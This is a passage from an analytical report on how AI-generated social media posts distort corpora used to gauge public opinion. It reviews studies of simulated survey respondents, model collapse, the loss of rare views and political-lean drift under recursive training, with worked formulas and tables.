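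Because people choose what to post, AI-assisted posts probably show correctly which side the writer is on in most cases, but they are less reliable about how strongly the writer holds the view, their reasons and who they are. These posts could also improve the record of public opinion if AI helps people post who otherwise wouldn't, such as those who find it hard to write in English. Deleting every AI-assisted post would remove those people's opinions from the corpus.

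### Posts with no person's opinion behind them

When software runs an account with an invented life story, nobody checks whether the posts match their own opinion. The closest well-studied equivalent to such an account is a simulated survey respondent, where a model answers a questionnaire as a person fitting a given description would.

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey, generating 30 versions of each person. The questions covered immigration and whether various kinds of behaviour are justifiable. The averages were moderately accurate, but the simulated people disagreed with each other too little. The correlations between their opinions also bore little resemblance to those among real Singaporeans. This happened whether the model answered in small steps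 or produced all of a person's answers at once.

Training on real answers helps only partly. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, models fine-tuned on an earlier wave of a survey became better at predicting which questions would divide people most, but still underestimated how much people would disagree. Without this training, the basic model still correctly predicted differences between groups on three of the four characteristics tested. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found more serious errors, with simulated samples that flattened groups or turned them into caricatures.

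A simulation can get the answers to every question in the right proportions and still leave out many kinds of people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this by treating a person's answers to 100 questions as a single point. For each real person, they found the distance to the nearest simulated person. They took the distance that covers 95% of real people and divided it by the same figure for the nearest other real person:

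gap = D95(real to simulated) / D95(real to other real).

A gap of 1 means that the simulated people resemble real people as closely as a second sample of real people would. Six models had gaps of 1.20 to 1.28 on the World Values Survey and 1.28 to 1.37 on an American election survey. Kumagae and Kaneko also built artificial people by drawing each answer at random, in proportion to how often real people gave it and independently of the person's other answers. These people's answers were incoherent as a set, but their gaps on the two surveys, 1.16 and 1.25, were smaller than any of the six models'.

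That comparison favours the random method, because it used the real answers it was trying to match. Larger models, including GPT-5.4, sometimes did about as well as the random method or better. But no model in any setting matched a simple statistical method that also accounted for how pairs of answers go together. Some models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, gave answers that clustered around those of typical people, while others produced combinations of answers unlike those of anyone in the survey.

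Synthetic posts can match the share of people who hold each opinion on every question and still misrepresent people. For example, the invented accounts might include the right share of people who support closing the high street and the right share of shopkeepers, but no shopkeepers who support the closure. A language model trained on these posts would learn the correct overall level of support but miss the shopkeepers who support the closure.

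Results from simulated surveys may not apply exactly to social media. Researchers choose simulated people to match a population, but someone running fake accounts may have them all express the same opinion. Ordinary users' prompts also vary more than a single researcher's.

### How the mixture changes

In an invented example, human posts on a five-point question split 30/15/10/15/30 from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and synthetic posts, which are mostly moderate, split 5/25/40/25/5. The formula for the share in a mixed corpus, (1 − c)h + cs, applies separately to each option. If 20% of the posts are synthetic (c = 0.2), the share that strongly agrees is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25%. The same calculation for the other options gives an overall split of 25/17/16/17/25.

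The table compares this case with other kinds of synthetic posts. In the "mostly extreme" case, the synthetic posts split 40/10/0/10/40 percent across the five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The average counts "strongly agree" as 5 and "strongly disagree" as 1. Representativeness is the Santurkar score, measured against the human posts. All the figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real platform.

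| Posts in the corpus | Split (%) | Average | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 30/15/10/15/30 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 20% synthetic, mostly moderate | 25/17/16/17/25 | 3.00 | 0.96 |
| 20% synthetic, mostly extreme | 32/14/8/14/32 | 3.00 | 0.985 |
| 20% synthetic, all "strongly agree" | 44/12/8/12/24 | 3.40 | 0.90 |
| 8% synthetic, all "strongly agree" | 35.6/13.8/9.2/13.8/27.6 | 3.16 | 0.96 |

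Moderate synthetic posts leave the average opinion unchanged, but the share of posts at the two extremes falls from 60% to 50%. The variance, a measure of how spread out opinions are, falls from 2.70 to 2.34. A study that reported only the average would miss these changes.

Posts from a one-sided campaign shift the average opinion, and they lower representativeness more per post than moderate posts do because each is further from what people think. In these examples, a campaign that makes up 8% of posts lowers the representativeness score to 0.96, as do moderate posts that make up 20%. The scores match even though the campaign makes the corpus overstate support for the proposal, while the moderate posts make it understate strong opinions on both sides. Such campaigns may be becoming more common. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) found increasing amounts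 of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election.

The "mostly moderate" case resembles what Abdulhai and colleagues found among heavy users, and the "mostly extreme" case is closer to Röttger's results. A real corpus would contain both kinds of post, and their effects on the extremes would partly cancel out. A campaign would still shift the average unless other posts happened to shift it the opposite way.

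## Model collapse and the loss of rare views

The mixtures above involve a single round of contamination. But a model trained on a mixed corpus also writes posts, which later models learn from. Researchers call this recursive training. They call the damage it can do, especially the loss of rare content, model collapse, though their definitions vary.

Shumailov and colleagues, whose paper in *Nature* made the term "model collapse" widely known, distinguish early collapse from late collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of a distribution, where rare cases lie. In late collapse, its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. Early collapse is the bigger concern for representing public opinion, because a model could lose the views of small groups while still writing well.

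### Three ways to lose a view

Suppose that in 1% of the human-written posts about the high street, the writer wants it closed to cars only on market days. Shumailov and colleagues describe three kinds of error that could remove this view.

They consider finite sampling the main source of error. A model writes a limited number of posts, and by chance few or none of them may mention market days. The next model then has little or nothing to learn the view from. This error shrinks as the number of posts grows.

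More data doesn't solve the problem of limited capacity. The researchers give the example of fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The curve's peak can fall between the two, where there is hardly any data. Similarly, a model that is too small might merge the market-day group with undecided people.

Imperfect training can cause a model to lose content even if the model is large enough and has unlimited data, because the training procedure favours some solutions over others. For example, the model might learn common patterns first, and training might stop before it learns the rare ones.

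The losses compound because each model's training data comes from the previous model. If the first model mentions market days half as often as people do, the second is trained on that lower share and may reduce it again. The errors can also partly cancel out.

In their language-model experiment, the team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model that is tiny by today's standards, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue each 64-token block with 64 tokens of its own, then fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. When they kept none of the original text, the output deteriorated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

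This is weak evidence about today's web, where far more human text remains. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which tends to drop rare content by itself because it looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random.

### What happens to a view held by 1%

The sampling error is simple enough to calculate. If a model has learned that 1% of posts mention market days, and it writes n posts independently, the chance that none of them does is

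(1 − 0.01)ⁿ.

If a model expresses views as often as people hold them, a view held by 1% of people has about a 37% chance of being absent from 100 independently written posts. The chance depends mainly on the average number of posts that would express the view, which is one in this case. It falls to about 5% if the average is three and to less than 0.01% if it is ten. A view held by one person in a thousand is therefore about as likely to be lost from 1,000 posts as a view held by 1% is from 100.

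Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out what happens over many rounds. The mathematics is the same as for genetic drift, in which gene variants in a small population become more or less common by chance. Let μ be a view's share of the corpus, and suppose that n newly generated posts replace the whole corpus in each round. The view's share in the next round then has

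average μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/n.

A rare view's expected share stays the same from round to round because sampling isn't biased against it. But if a round happens to contain no posts expressing the view, it can't return if the model gives zero probability to anything absent from its training data.

A view can keep its expected share and still be very likely to vanish. If the process runs long enough, a view that starts at 1% of the corpus disappears in 99 runs out of 100 and takes over the entire corpus in the remaining one, so its average share is still 1%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for this reason that averages over many runs are a poor guide, and points out that developers care about the one model they train and can't afford to train many and average the results.

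The variance also determines how fast diversity falls. The chance that two randomly chosen posts express different views is 2μ(1 − μ) if there are only two views. The average of the squared share in the next round is μ² + μ(1 − μ)/n, so the average of μ(1 − μ) becomes

μ(1 − μ) × (1 − 1/n).

Each round therefore multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/n. With 100 posts, diversity halves after about 69 rounds, and with 1,000 posts after about 693. If synthetic posts replace a fifth of the corpus in each round, the loss is five times slower according to Riis's formula.

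Real language models never give a word a probability of exactly zero, so they lose content less abruptly. Riis explains that a model that falls back on shorter contexts when it lacks examples can keep every word and still lose distinctive phrases. He showed this with a simple model of three-word sequences from Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Over ten rounds of retraining, rare sequences vanished and the text became more generic. In posts about the high street, a model might keep the words "market days" but lose the argument for closing the street on those days.

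Random sampling, then, mainly threatens views that appear in only a handful of posts, but the usual settings for generating text can remove rare views much faster. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) singles out low temperature, a setting that makes likely words even likelier. At temperature τ, a model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one word decides whether a post takes the market-day view, and the model gives that word a 1% probability, then at a temperature of 0.7 the view appears in only 0.14% of generated posts. If the next model learns that share and uses the same setting, the view falls to 0.008%.

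### Replacing human text or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues assume in their proofs that each round of synthetic text replaces all earlier text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with accumulation, where new text is added to the old.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. Each new model predicted held-out stories less well when the new collection replaced the training data, but the models did as well as before or better when it was added to the existing data, at both temperatures tested (0.3 and 1.0). A larger training set alone doesn't explain the difference, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data with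 purely synthetic sets that grew just as large.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. The experiment shows that accumulation preserved what the trained models had learned from those stories, which probably contained fewer rare views than human posts do.

The team also proved that accumulation limits the damage in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let E₁ be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. The error of model t is then

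- with replacement: E₁ × t
- with accumulation: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²).

By the tenth model, replacing the old data with each new batch has multiplied the error by 10, while accumulating the batches has multiplied it by only 1.55. With accumulation, the multiplier never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its random errors have less effect.

The same reasoning applies to sampling opinions. With 100 posts per round, accumulation reduces expected diversity by at most about 0.6%, however many rounds follow. The original human post about market days also stays in the corpus, so the view can't disappear from it.

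Both calculations assume random errors, but the errors don't average out if every model under-represents the same view. Suppose a view starts at 3% of the corpus and each model expresses it at k times its current share, where k is 0.5. After ten rounds of replacement, its share is 3% × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.003%. With accumulation and equal batches, round t multiplies the share by (t + k)/(t + 1), so the loss is much slower but doesn't stop, and the share is about 1% after ten rounds.

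Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, showed that accumulation prevents collapse only if the model also meets certain conditions. They studied maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. If small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the predictions, some standard statistical conditions hold, and each round has enough samples, accumulation keeps every model close to the truth, even as the human share of the data approaches zero.

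Barzilai and Shamir also constructed cases where accumulation fails quickly. In one, the first model is nearly perfect but gives a tiny probability to values that never occur in the real data. If even one such value appears in the synthetic samples, the next model gives it far too much weight and ends up clearly wrong, however large the samples are. This is like a model inferring a political movement that doesn't exist from one synthetic post. Barzilai and Shamir call these cases artificial and think that neural networks mostly meet their conditions for accumulation to work, at least approximately. The counterexamples therefore show that accumulation doesn't always work, but give little reason to expect a sudden failure in practice.

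### Small shares of synthetic text

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion, that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. By this they mean that larger training sets stop improving the model. In the simplest case they studied, a linear regression on mixed data, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + c²m²,

where n is the amount of data, d the number of inputs, σ² the noise, c the contamination rate and m the typical mismatch between synthetic and real data. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

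The second term is the square of cm, and cm closely resembles c(s − h), the shift in opinion from contamination. In the high street example, the corpus overstates support for closure by eight points, and collecting a million more posts in the same proportions would not reduce that error.

The formula also shows why "collapse" can sound worse than it is. If m is 1, a contamination rate of 20% leaves a permanent error of 0.04, while a rate of 1% leaves only 0.0001. The formula has no threshold at 1% or any other rate, because any share above zero leaves some error. *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of model collapse and of how models learn from their prompts, gives the figure as 0.1% rather than 1% in its review of earlier work.

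Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected this improvement to eventually plateau, or at least become very slow.

These results are compatible with the finding that accumulation keeps error bounded, because an error can stay within a limit without falling to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, argue that much of the dispute comes from differing definitions of model collapse, of which they found eight in 28 papers. Under some definitions, any increase in average error is collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Other definitions refer to the loss of rare data, a loss of overall variety or the appearance of made-up content.

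In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped increasing. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about the OPT-125m experiment, where average error on the original text levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

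Critics also object that the most alarming results assume unrealistic conditions. Existing text remains available after a model is trained, and developers use more data and better filters with each generation. In the simplest sampling model, the time until every output is identical is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of variety. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, reaching that point would take trillions of language models.

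A single view can vanish much sooner than that. For a view expressed in 1% of 1,000 posts, the same theory gives an average of about 110 rounds until the view either disappears or takes over. That is still a long time if developers train a new base model every year, so the timescale argument is sound for random sampling, but it doesn't cover low-temperature sampling or other systematic pressures.

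Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers aren't fully independent. Even these sceptics expect models to lose some rare data, though they say nobody knows how much or how quickly. They also note that the guarantees for accumulation concern average error, and that researchers had not yet established how accumulation affects the other kinds of collapse.

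### When people and filters choose what survives

People choose which posts to publish, users vote on them, and developers filter what they collect, whereas pure sampling treats all posts alike. Riis distinguishes two kinds of selection. In descriptive selection, whatever is statistically typical enters the public record, and the corpus gradually loses any structure that a model with a short memory couldn't produce. In normative selection, publication favors quality, correctness or novelty, and richer structure can survive.

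Software and mathematical proofs have objective tests, so selection can reward what works. Riis warns that selection in open-ended prose may instead reinforce what social or editorial preferences already favour. For example, votes on a forum might preserve a rare view on rent control if members reward new arguments, but would speed its loss if they vote down unpopular opinions. Riis's theory covers patterns of words in very simple models, so applying it to opinions is an inference.

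Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, proved that selection can defeat accumulation. In their model, each generation produces more samples than it needs and keeps those closest to a reference that covers only part of the population. The selected samples join all the earlier data. The average of the pool moves towards the reference, and its variance shrinks towards zero in proportion to at most

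t^(−ψ),

where t is the number of rounds and ψ is larger when selection removes more variety. If ψ is 0.5, four times as many rounds halve the variance. This is slower than under replacement, but without selection the variance would have settled near its original level.

The researchers had hospitals and banks in mind, which may have to check synthetic data against their own incomplete records. Something similar may happen with web data when a quality classifier learns to recognize good text partly from chatbot answers. If those answers rarely include a certain kind of argument, the classifier may give low scores even to human posts that contain it.

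The comparison is limited because the proof assumes bell-shaped data and repeated selection towards one fixed target, while developers change their filters and mostly score the quality of writing. In the experiment with YouTube comments described earlier, varied AI comments and human comments survived ordinary filtering about equally well, but the experiment didn't track rare views, so it doesn't rule out this effect. Qiao and colleagues also show that, in theory, a reference covering the whole population would solve the problem.

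### Which assumptions fit the web

The table compares what the studies assume about the data.

| Study | Old human text | New human text | Errors in synthetic text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | None, or a 10% sample | None | From sampling, capacity and training | Rare content disappears first |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All kept | None | Random, in the proof | Average error stays bounded |
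| Barzilai and Shamir | All kept | None | Random | Models stay accurate if they meet the conditions |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed share of the data | Grows with the corpus | Systematic | More data stops helping |
| Qiao and colleagues | All kept | None | Selection towards one target | Variety shrinks towards zero |

The assumption that new data is added to old data fits the web much better than the assumption that it replaces old data, because old posts mostly remain available and developers keep their earlier crawls. Assuming that models' errors are systematic also fits better than assuming they are random, because studies repeatedly find that simulated survey respondents disagree with each other too little, which random errors wouldn't explain.

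Apart from Dohmatob and colleagues' mixtures, these set-ups leave out the new posts that people write every day. Such posts keep returning rare views to the corpus. Suppose people express a view in a constant share μ of their posts, synthetic posts make up a share c of all new text, and models express the view at k times its share in the corpus. The view's share, x, then settles where

x = (1 − c)μ + ckx, which gives x = μ(1 − c)/(1 − ck).

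For a 3% view with k at 0.5, x is about 2.7% if a fifth of new text is synthetic, 2% if half is, and 0.5% if nine-tenths is. The view becomes rarer but never vanishes. These estimates assume that people keep holding the view and posting about it, and that filters don't remove their posts. They could be too low if different models neglect different views. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that variety among models reduces the narrowing of ideas.

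Keeping old human-written posts in the training data preserves only the views those posts contain. Rare views on a new question, such as a tax proposed in 2026, will be in the data only if people post them now.

### Keeping general ability while losing minority views

Language models have become far more capable since 2023, even as AI text has spread across the web, so the general breakdown that some people predicted hasn't happened. This progress is only weak evidence that models still represent rare views, because losing those views would barely change average measures of performance.

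Suppose 1% of posts about the high street take the market-day view, but a model gives it a probability of 0.1%. The average extra penalty in next-word prediction is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

per post. If a post is 50 tokens long, that is less than 0.0003 per token, and only on posts about this one street. A model could express the view a tenth as often as people do without any visible change in its overall score.

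Experiments with images show a similar pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on photographs of faces. Even with accumulation, it stopped producing minor details such as glasses, although its faces still varied in major features such as gender. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that generated images bunched into many small clusters over repeated rounds of replacement, while their overall range stayed fairly stable. Models that at first produced new images ended up copying their training data. An opinion corpus could change in the same way, keeping both sides of a debate but fewer distinct positions within each.

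There is some evidence for language models too. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic training data, cites earlier work in which fluency and factual accuracy diverged under recursive training. It also cites an analysis in which the tail of a distribution was cut off instead of shrinking evenly, which would affect the rarest views most. According to *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), earlier studies found that feedback loops disproportionately harm the representation of minority groups.

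*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper on communities with little training data, argues that the main danger is models becoming narrow rather than producing gibberish. It adds that software for removing synthetic text may also delete authentic but unusual language. If so, filtering out synthetic posts to protect minority views could remove some of those views.

None of these experiments followed a particular minority opinion through several rounds of training on social media posts. From repeated training on tweets, researchers have so far learned more about political lean than about the loss of rare views. A direct test would train two series of models, one with synthetic posts and one without, and count how often each expresses the opinion unprompted and when asked for it. The unprompted and prompted counts could differ widely, as Gemma's answers about hostile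 motives did with and without a cue. The unprompted count matters more for recursive training, because a view that a model can express but rarely does will seldom reach the next round's training data.

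## Experiments on political lean in repeated training

Recursive training can also change the balance between views that are common enough to survive it. Bias amplification is the growth of an existing slant over rounds of recursive training. Unlike in model collapse, the text can stay fluent and varied while the slant grows. If 60% of posts about the high street favour closing it to cars, a later model might take that side 90% of the time and still write well, with varied arguments for each side. Checks for garbled text or lost vocabulary would not detect this shift.

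### How a slant can grow

Random sampling leaves a view's expected share unchanged, so bias amplification needs something that pushes the same way in every round. Low temperature, the generation setting that thins out rare views, can do this. Suppose one word decides which side a post takes, and each model trains only on the previous model's posts. At temperature τ, each round changes the odds of the more common side to

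new odds = (old odds)^(1/τ).

With τ at 0.7, one side's 60% share grows to 64%, 70%, 77%, 84% and then 92% over five rounds. With τ at 1, it stays at 60% because the model takes each side as often as its training data does. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), which studies loops with several models, cites earlier theory linking the stability of such loops to properties like this one.

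A model's earlier training can also push in one direction. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, describe this in terms of the model's parameters. Let u be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the output more slanted, and let ∇L be the gradient of the training loss. A training step of size η changes the slant by

−η (u · ∇L).

The slant therefore grows whenever a more slanted model would predict the training text better. This is nearly true by definition, but it means that a slant can grow even without sampling error.

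The researchers illustrated this with a simulation that used numbers between 0 and 1 instead of text. The "pre-training" data averaged 0.6 and the "fine-tuning" data averaged 0.5, with 100,000 samples of each to make sampling error negligible. During fine-tuning, each sample counted for more if the earlier model had considered it probable. If the weight is the earlier model's probability density, the average is 0.571 for the first model, then 0.583 and 0.591, and continues toward 0.6. Without the weights, the average stayed at 0.5. The numbers also became less spread out each round, which some definitions would count as model collapse. The simulation therefore shows that a slant can grow without sampling error, but it doesn't fully separate that growth from collapse.

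### Twenty rounds on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia

The most detailed experiments on social media text come from Kovač and colleagues, who used four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a model on 8,000 human texts and had it write new ones, which they added to a pool together with fresh human texts. In each later round, they chose a new base model at random from the four and fine-tuned it on 4,000 texts from the pool. They ran 20 rounds and repeated every experiment five times. As the rounds go on, the pool's contamination rate c approaches r, the synthetic share of each new batch.

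The human texts came from two collections of tweets, two of Reddit posts and one of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. For the larger tweet collection, the team kept only tweets posted before GPT-3's release in June 2020, so that they were very likely written by people.

On that collection, quality and diversity hardly changed over the 20 rounds when r was 1/16. They fell when r was 1/8 and fell further when it was 1/4. The losses were about the same size when r was 1/2 or higher.

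These thresholds come from small models and one set of tweets, so they aren't directly comparable with the detectors' figures for Reddit, X and LinkedIn. The same shares had different effects on other collections, and on Wikipedia the largest drops came at intermediate values of r. The thresholds also concern quality and diversity, so we can't infer from them what share of synthetic posts would be safe for political lean.

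To find out why collections differ, the team divided four of them into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each, with r at 1/8 and 1/4. Clusters with more varied wording tended to lose more quality and diversity. Clusters with more varied meanings or higher initial quality generally lost less. If that carries over to opinion, a forum where people make the same few points in many different words would be more exposed to these losses than one where they make many different points.

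The researchers also trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, then asked for each kind of text separately. They tested whether the properties of each source predicted losses in each kind of output. Of the 21 statistically significant predictors, only 3 linked a property of one source to losses in a different kind of output, such as a property of the Reddit posts to losses in the Wikipedia paragraphs. Those 3 may be due to chance. Testing six properties of each of the three sources against six outcomes gives 108 tests, 72 of them between different sources. At the usual 5% threshold, between 3 and 4 of those 72 would look significant on average if there were no effect.

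This suggests that heavy AI use on LinkedIn might change how a model writes LinkedIn posts without much changing how it writes Reddit comments. The result is less reassuring for questions about public opinion, because the prompts in the experiment named the type of text. Somebody who asks a chatbot what voters think of a tax names no platform, so the answer could draw on all of them.

### Extreme tweets give way to neutral ones

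To study political lean, Kovač and colleagues used US senators' tweets from 2021. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral. The researchers split the tweets into a left-wing and a right-wing set, mixed the two in five proportions, and ran a chain on each mixture.

The generated tweets became more neutral over the rounds of training. The shares of extreme left and extreme right tweets tended to fall, the neutral share rose, and the shares of moderately partisan tweets stayed about the same. Few of the generated tweets were non-political, so the models were still writing about politics.

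The effect of repeated training on the average political lean depended on the human tweets. When these were extreme, on either side, the lean shrank. When they were moderately left-wing, it grew, and when they were moderately right-wing, it reversed. The shift to the left was clearer when the researchers left out the neutral tweets. They suggest that repeated training has two tendencies, one towards neutral text and one towards left-wing text.

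These three outcomes sound like three different processes, but a single pull towards a point slightly left of neutral would produce all of them. Let x be the lean of the human tweets, a the point towards which the models drift, and k the share of the distance that a chain covers. The final lean is then

x + k(a − x).

The table uses invented values, with a at 45 and k at two-thirds.

| Lean of human tweets | Lean after the chain | Effect |
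|---|---|---|
| 20 (strongly left) | 37 | Reduced |
| 48 (slightly left) | 46 | Amplified |
| 53 (slightly right) | 48 | Reversed |
| 80 (strongly right) | 57 | Reduced |

On this reading, "amplification" is a slightly misleading word for what happened to the moderately left-wing tweets. The models were moving towards their own lean, which happened to be further left, rather than exaggerating the slant in the data. The size and direction of the drift caused by synthetic posts would then depend on the models people use to write them as well as on what people think.

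The drift to neutral also means that the training data for a model at the end of such a chain would contain few examples of strong partisans from either party, although the Senate has many.

### A drift to the right in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues found the opposite shift. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote continuations of passages from those articles, and the researchers trained the next model on those continuations.

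A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection labelled the articles GPT-2 generated. Before the researchers fine-tuned the model, 46.8% of its articles were labelled right-leaning, 47.9% centrist and about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. Training on synthetic articles then raised it to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth round, after which it levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so almost all of the increase came from a fall in the left-leaning share.

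One article began as an NBC News piece on why Donald Trump would find it hard to soften his position on immigration. By the fourth round, it had become praise for "a man of action" and wrongly credited Barack Obama with signing Trump's travel ban. By the tenth round, it mostly repeated the words "the president", yet the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning. Lean scores from the later rounds therefore partly reflect how the classifier handles nonsense.

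The paper's main experiment doesn't support its conclusion that bias amplification persists even when researchers prevent model collapse. When the team kept either a random 10% of the human articles or all the earlier data in every round, text quality held up and the right-leaning share was about 42% after ten rounds, lower than at the start. A third remedy, training for longer on each round's data, reduced the slant only in the early rounds and made the text worse.

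The support comes from a second experiment, in which all the human articles were from centrist outlets. Keeping 10% of them prevented collapse, but the share of centrist output still grew from 72.9% to 88.2%. The researchers count this as amplification, but the output was moving towards the human data. Repeated training on the same centrist articles might have had much the same effect without any synthetic text.

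The researchers also looked inside the model for separate causes of the changes in political lean and text quality. Across 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, the weights of 3,243 of its 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in political lean, and those of 1,033 correlated with changes in text quality. Only 389 neurons were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 by chance, so the overlap gives no sign that the same neurons are behind both problems. The correlations also don't establish that either group causes the changes, since two things that both change over successive rounds can be correlated without one causing the other.

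### When users' behaviour feeds back

People who dislike a chatbot's answers may stop using it, and the developer then collects less data from people like them. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of feedback in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. "Performative" means that a model's behaviour changes the data it later learns from. They used several models newer than GPT-2, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B, and news articles from the same collection as the GPT-2 study.

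The researchers trained the first model on 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles. In each later round, they reduced the left-leaning share, as if left-leaning users were leaving, and trained the next model on text the previous one had written. They also trained a separate chain of models on the same changing mixture, but used only human-written articles. The table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B's continuations that a classifier labelled right-leaning, on a balanced set of test articles.

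| Training method | Start | After three rounds, human text | After three rounds, synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model continues from the last | 55.9% | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Each model restarts from the base model | 55.9% | 60.9% | 64.9% |

When training continued from the previous model each time, the right-leaning share rose by 15.5 points on synthetic text and 3.9 points on human articles, so the synthetic text accounts for the 11.6-point difference. When training restarted from the base model each time, synthetic text added only 4 points. Restarting stops a slant from building up in the parameters, but the slant can still build up in the data.

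Accumulating old data slowed the increase in the lean but didn't bring it back towards balance. Wang, Cai and colleagues note that this conflicts with the GPT-2 result. The results may differ partly because their accumulated data was designed to become more right-leaning, while the human articles in the GPT-2 study stayed evenly divided.

The experiment involved no real users. The researchers set the rate at which one side left, so they could show the effects of such behaviour but did not test whether people behave that way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a more complicated loop, in which a model's output changes what users like, and users' choices then determine which outputs the next model learns from. It cites work on several models learning from one another's output, which could strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of users' selections,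 even well-intentioned ones.

The comparison with human articles is the best feature of Wang and Cai's experiment, because training on human text can also harm a model. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) tested this by continuing the pre-training of language models on either junk Twitter/X posts (trivial and unchallenging content) or a control set of other posts. It reports that the models trained on junk declined in cognitive ability, and that the decline persisted after attempts to repair it. The harm came from the poor quality of the posts rather than from synthetic text, so an experiment that compares synthetic posts only with excellent human writing could mistake the effects of poor quality for those of synthetic text.

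### Why the tweets went left and the news went right

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could affect political lean.

| | Kovač and colleagues | Wang, Wu and colleagues | Wang, Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four, with 1 to 2 billion parameters | GPT-2 | Several, up to 8 billion parameters |
| Human text | Senators' tweets, 2021 | News articles, 2012–2018 | Articles from the same news collection |
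| Fresh human text in later rounds | Yes | Only as prompts | Only as prompts |
| Scoring | Llama 3.3 70B, from 0 to 100 | Classifier: left, centre or right | Classifier: left or right |
| Drift | To neutral and slightly left | To the right | To the right |

The starting model may explain part of the difference in the direction of drift, but not all of it. GPT-2 wrote very little left-leaning news even before fine-tuning, while recent models more often lean left, as Olmo 3's base model did in the study by Ceron and colleagues. However, Llama 3.1 8B also drifted right on news. Kovač and colleagues ran separate chains on senators' tweets with each of their four models and found a similar drift to the left in all of them, though it was somewhat weaker with Llama 3.2 1B and somewhat stronger with Falcon3 1B.

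Scoring seems a more likely cause. In the news experiments, the classifier learned from human-written articles labelled with their outlet's rating, so it labels a text "right-leaning" when the text resembles articles from right-leaning outlets. The resemblance could be in subject or style as well as opinion. Both news studies used the same collection and a similar classifier, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. The first model in Wang and Cai's study learned from articles that were 60% left-leaning, yet the classifier labelled most of its output right-leaning, which suggests that either the model or the classifier had a strong lean of its own.

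The tweet study has a similar weakness. Its team compared the judge's quality scores with human ratings of short stories and found a correlation of about 0.52, in line with an earlier AI judge, but they describe no such check for political lean. If the judge placed every tweet five points too far left, the error would cancel out when comparing rounds. But if the judge tended to call vague or clumsy tweets neutral, its error could change from round to round, because the tweets might become vaguer and clumsier.

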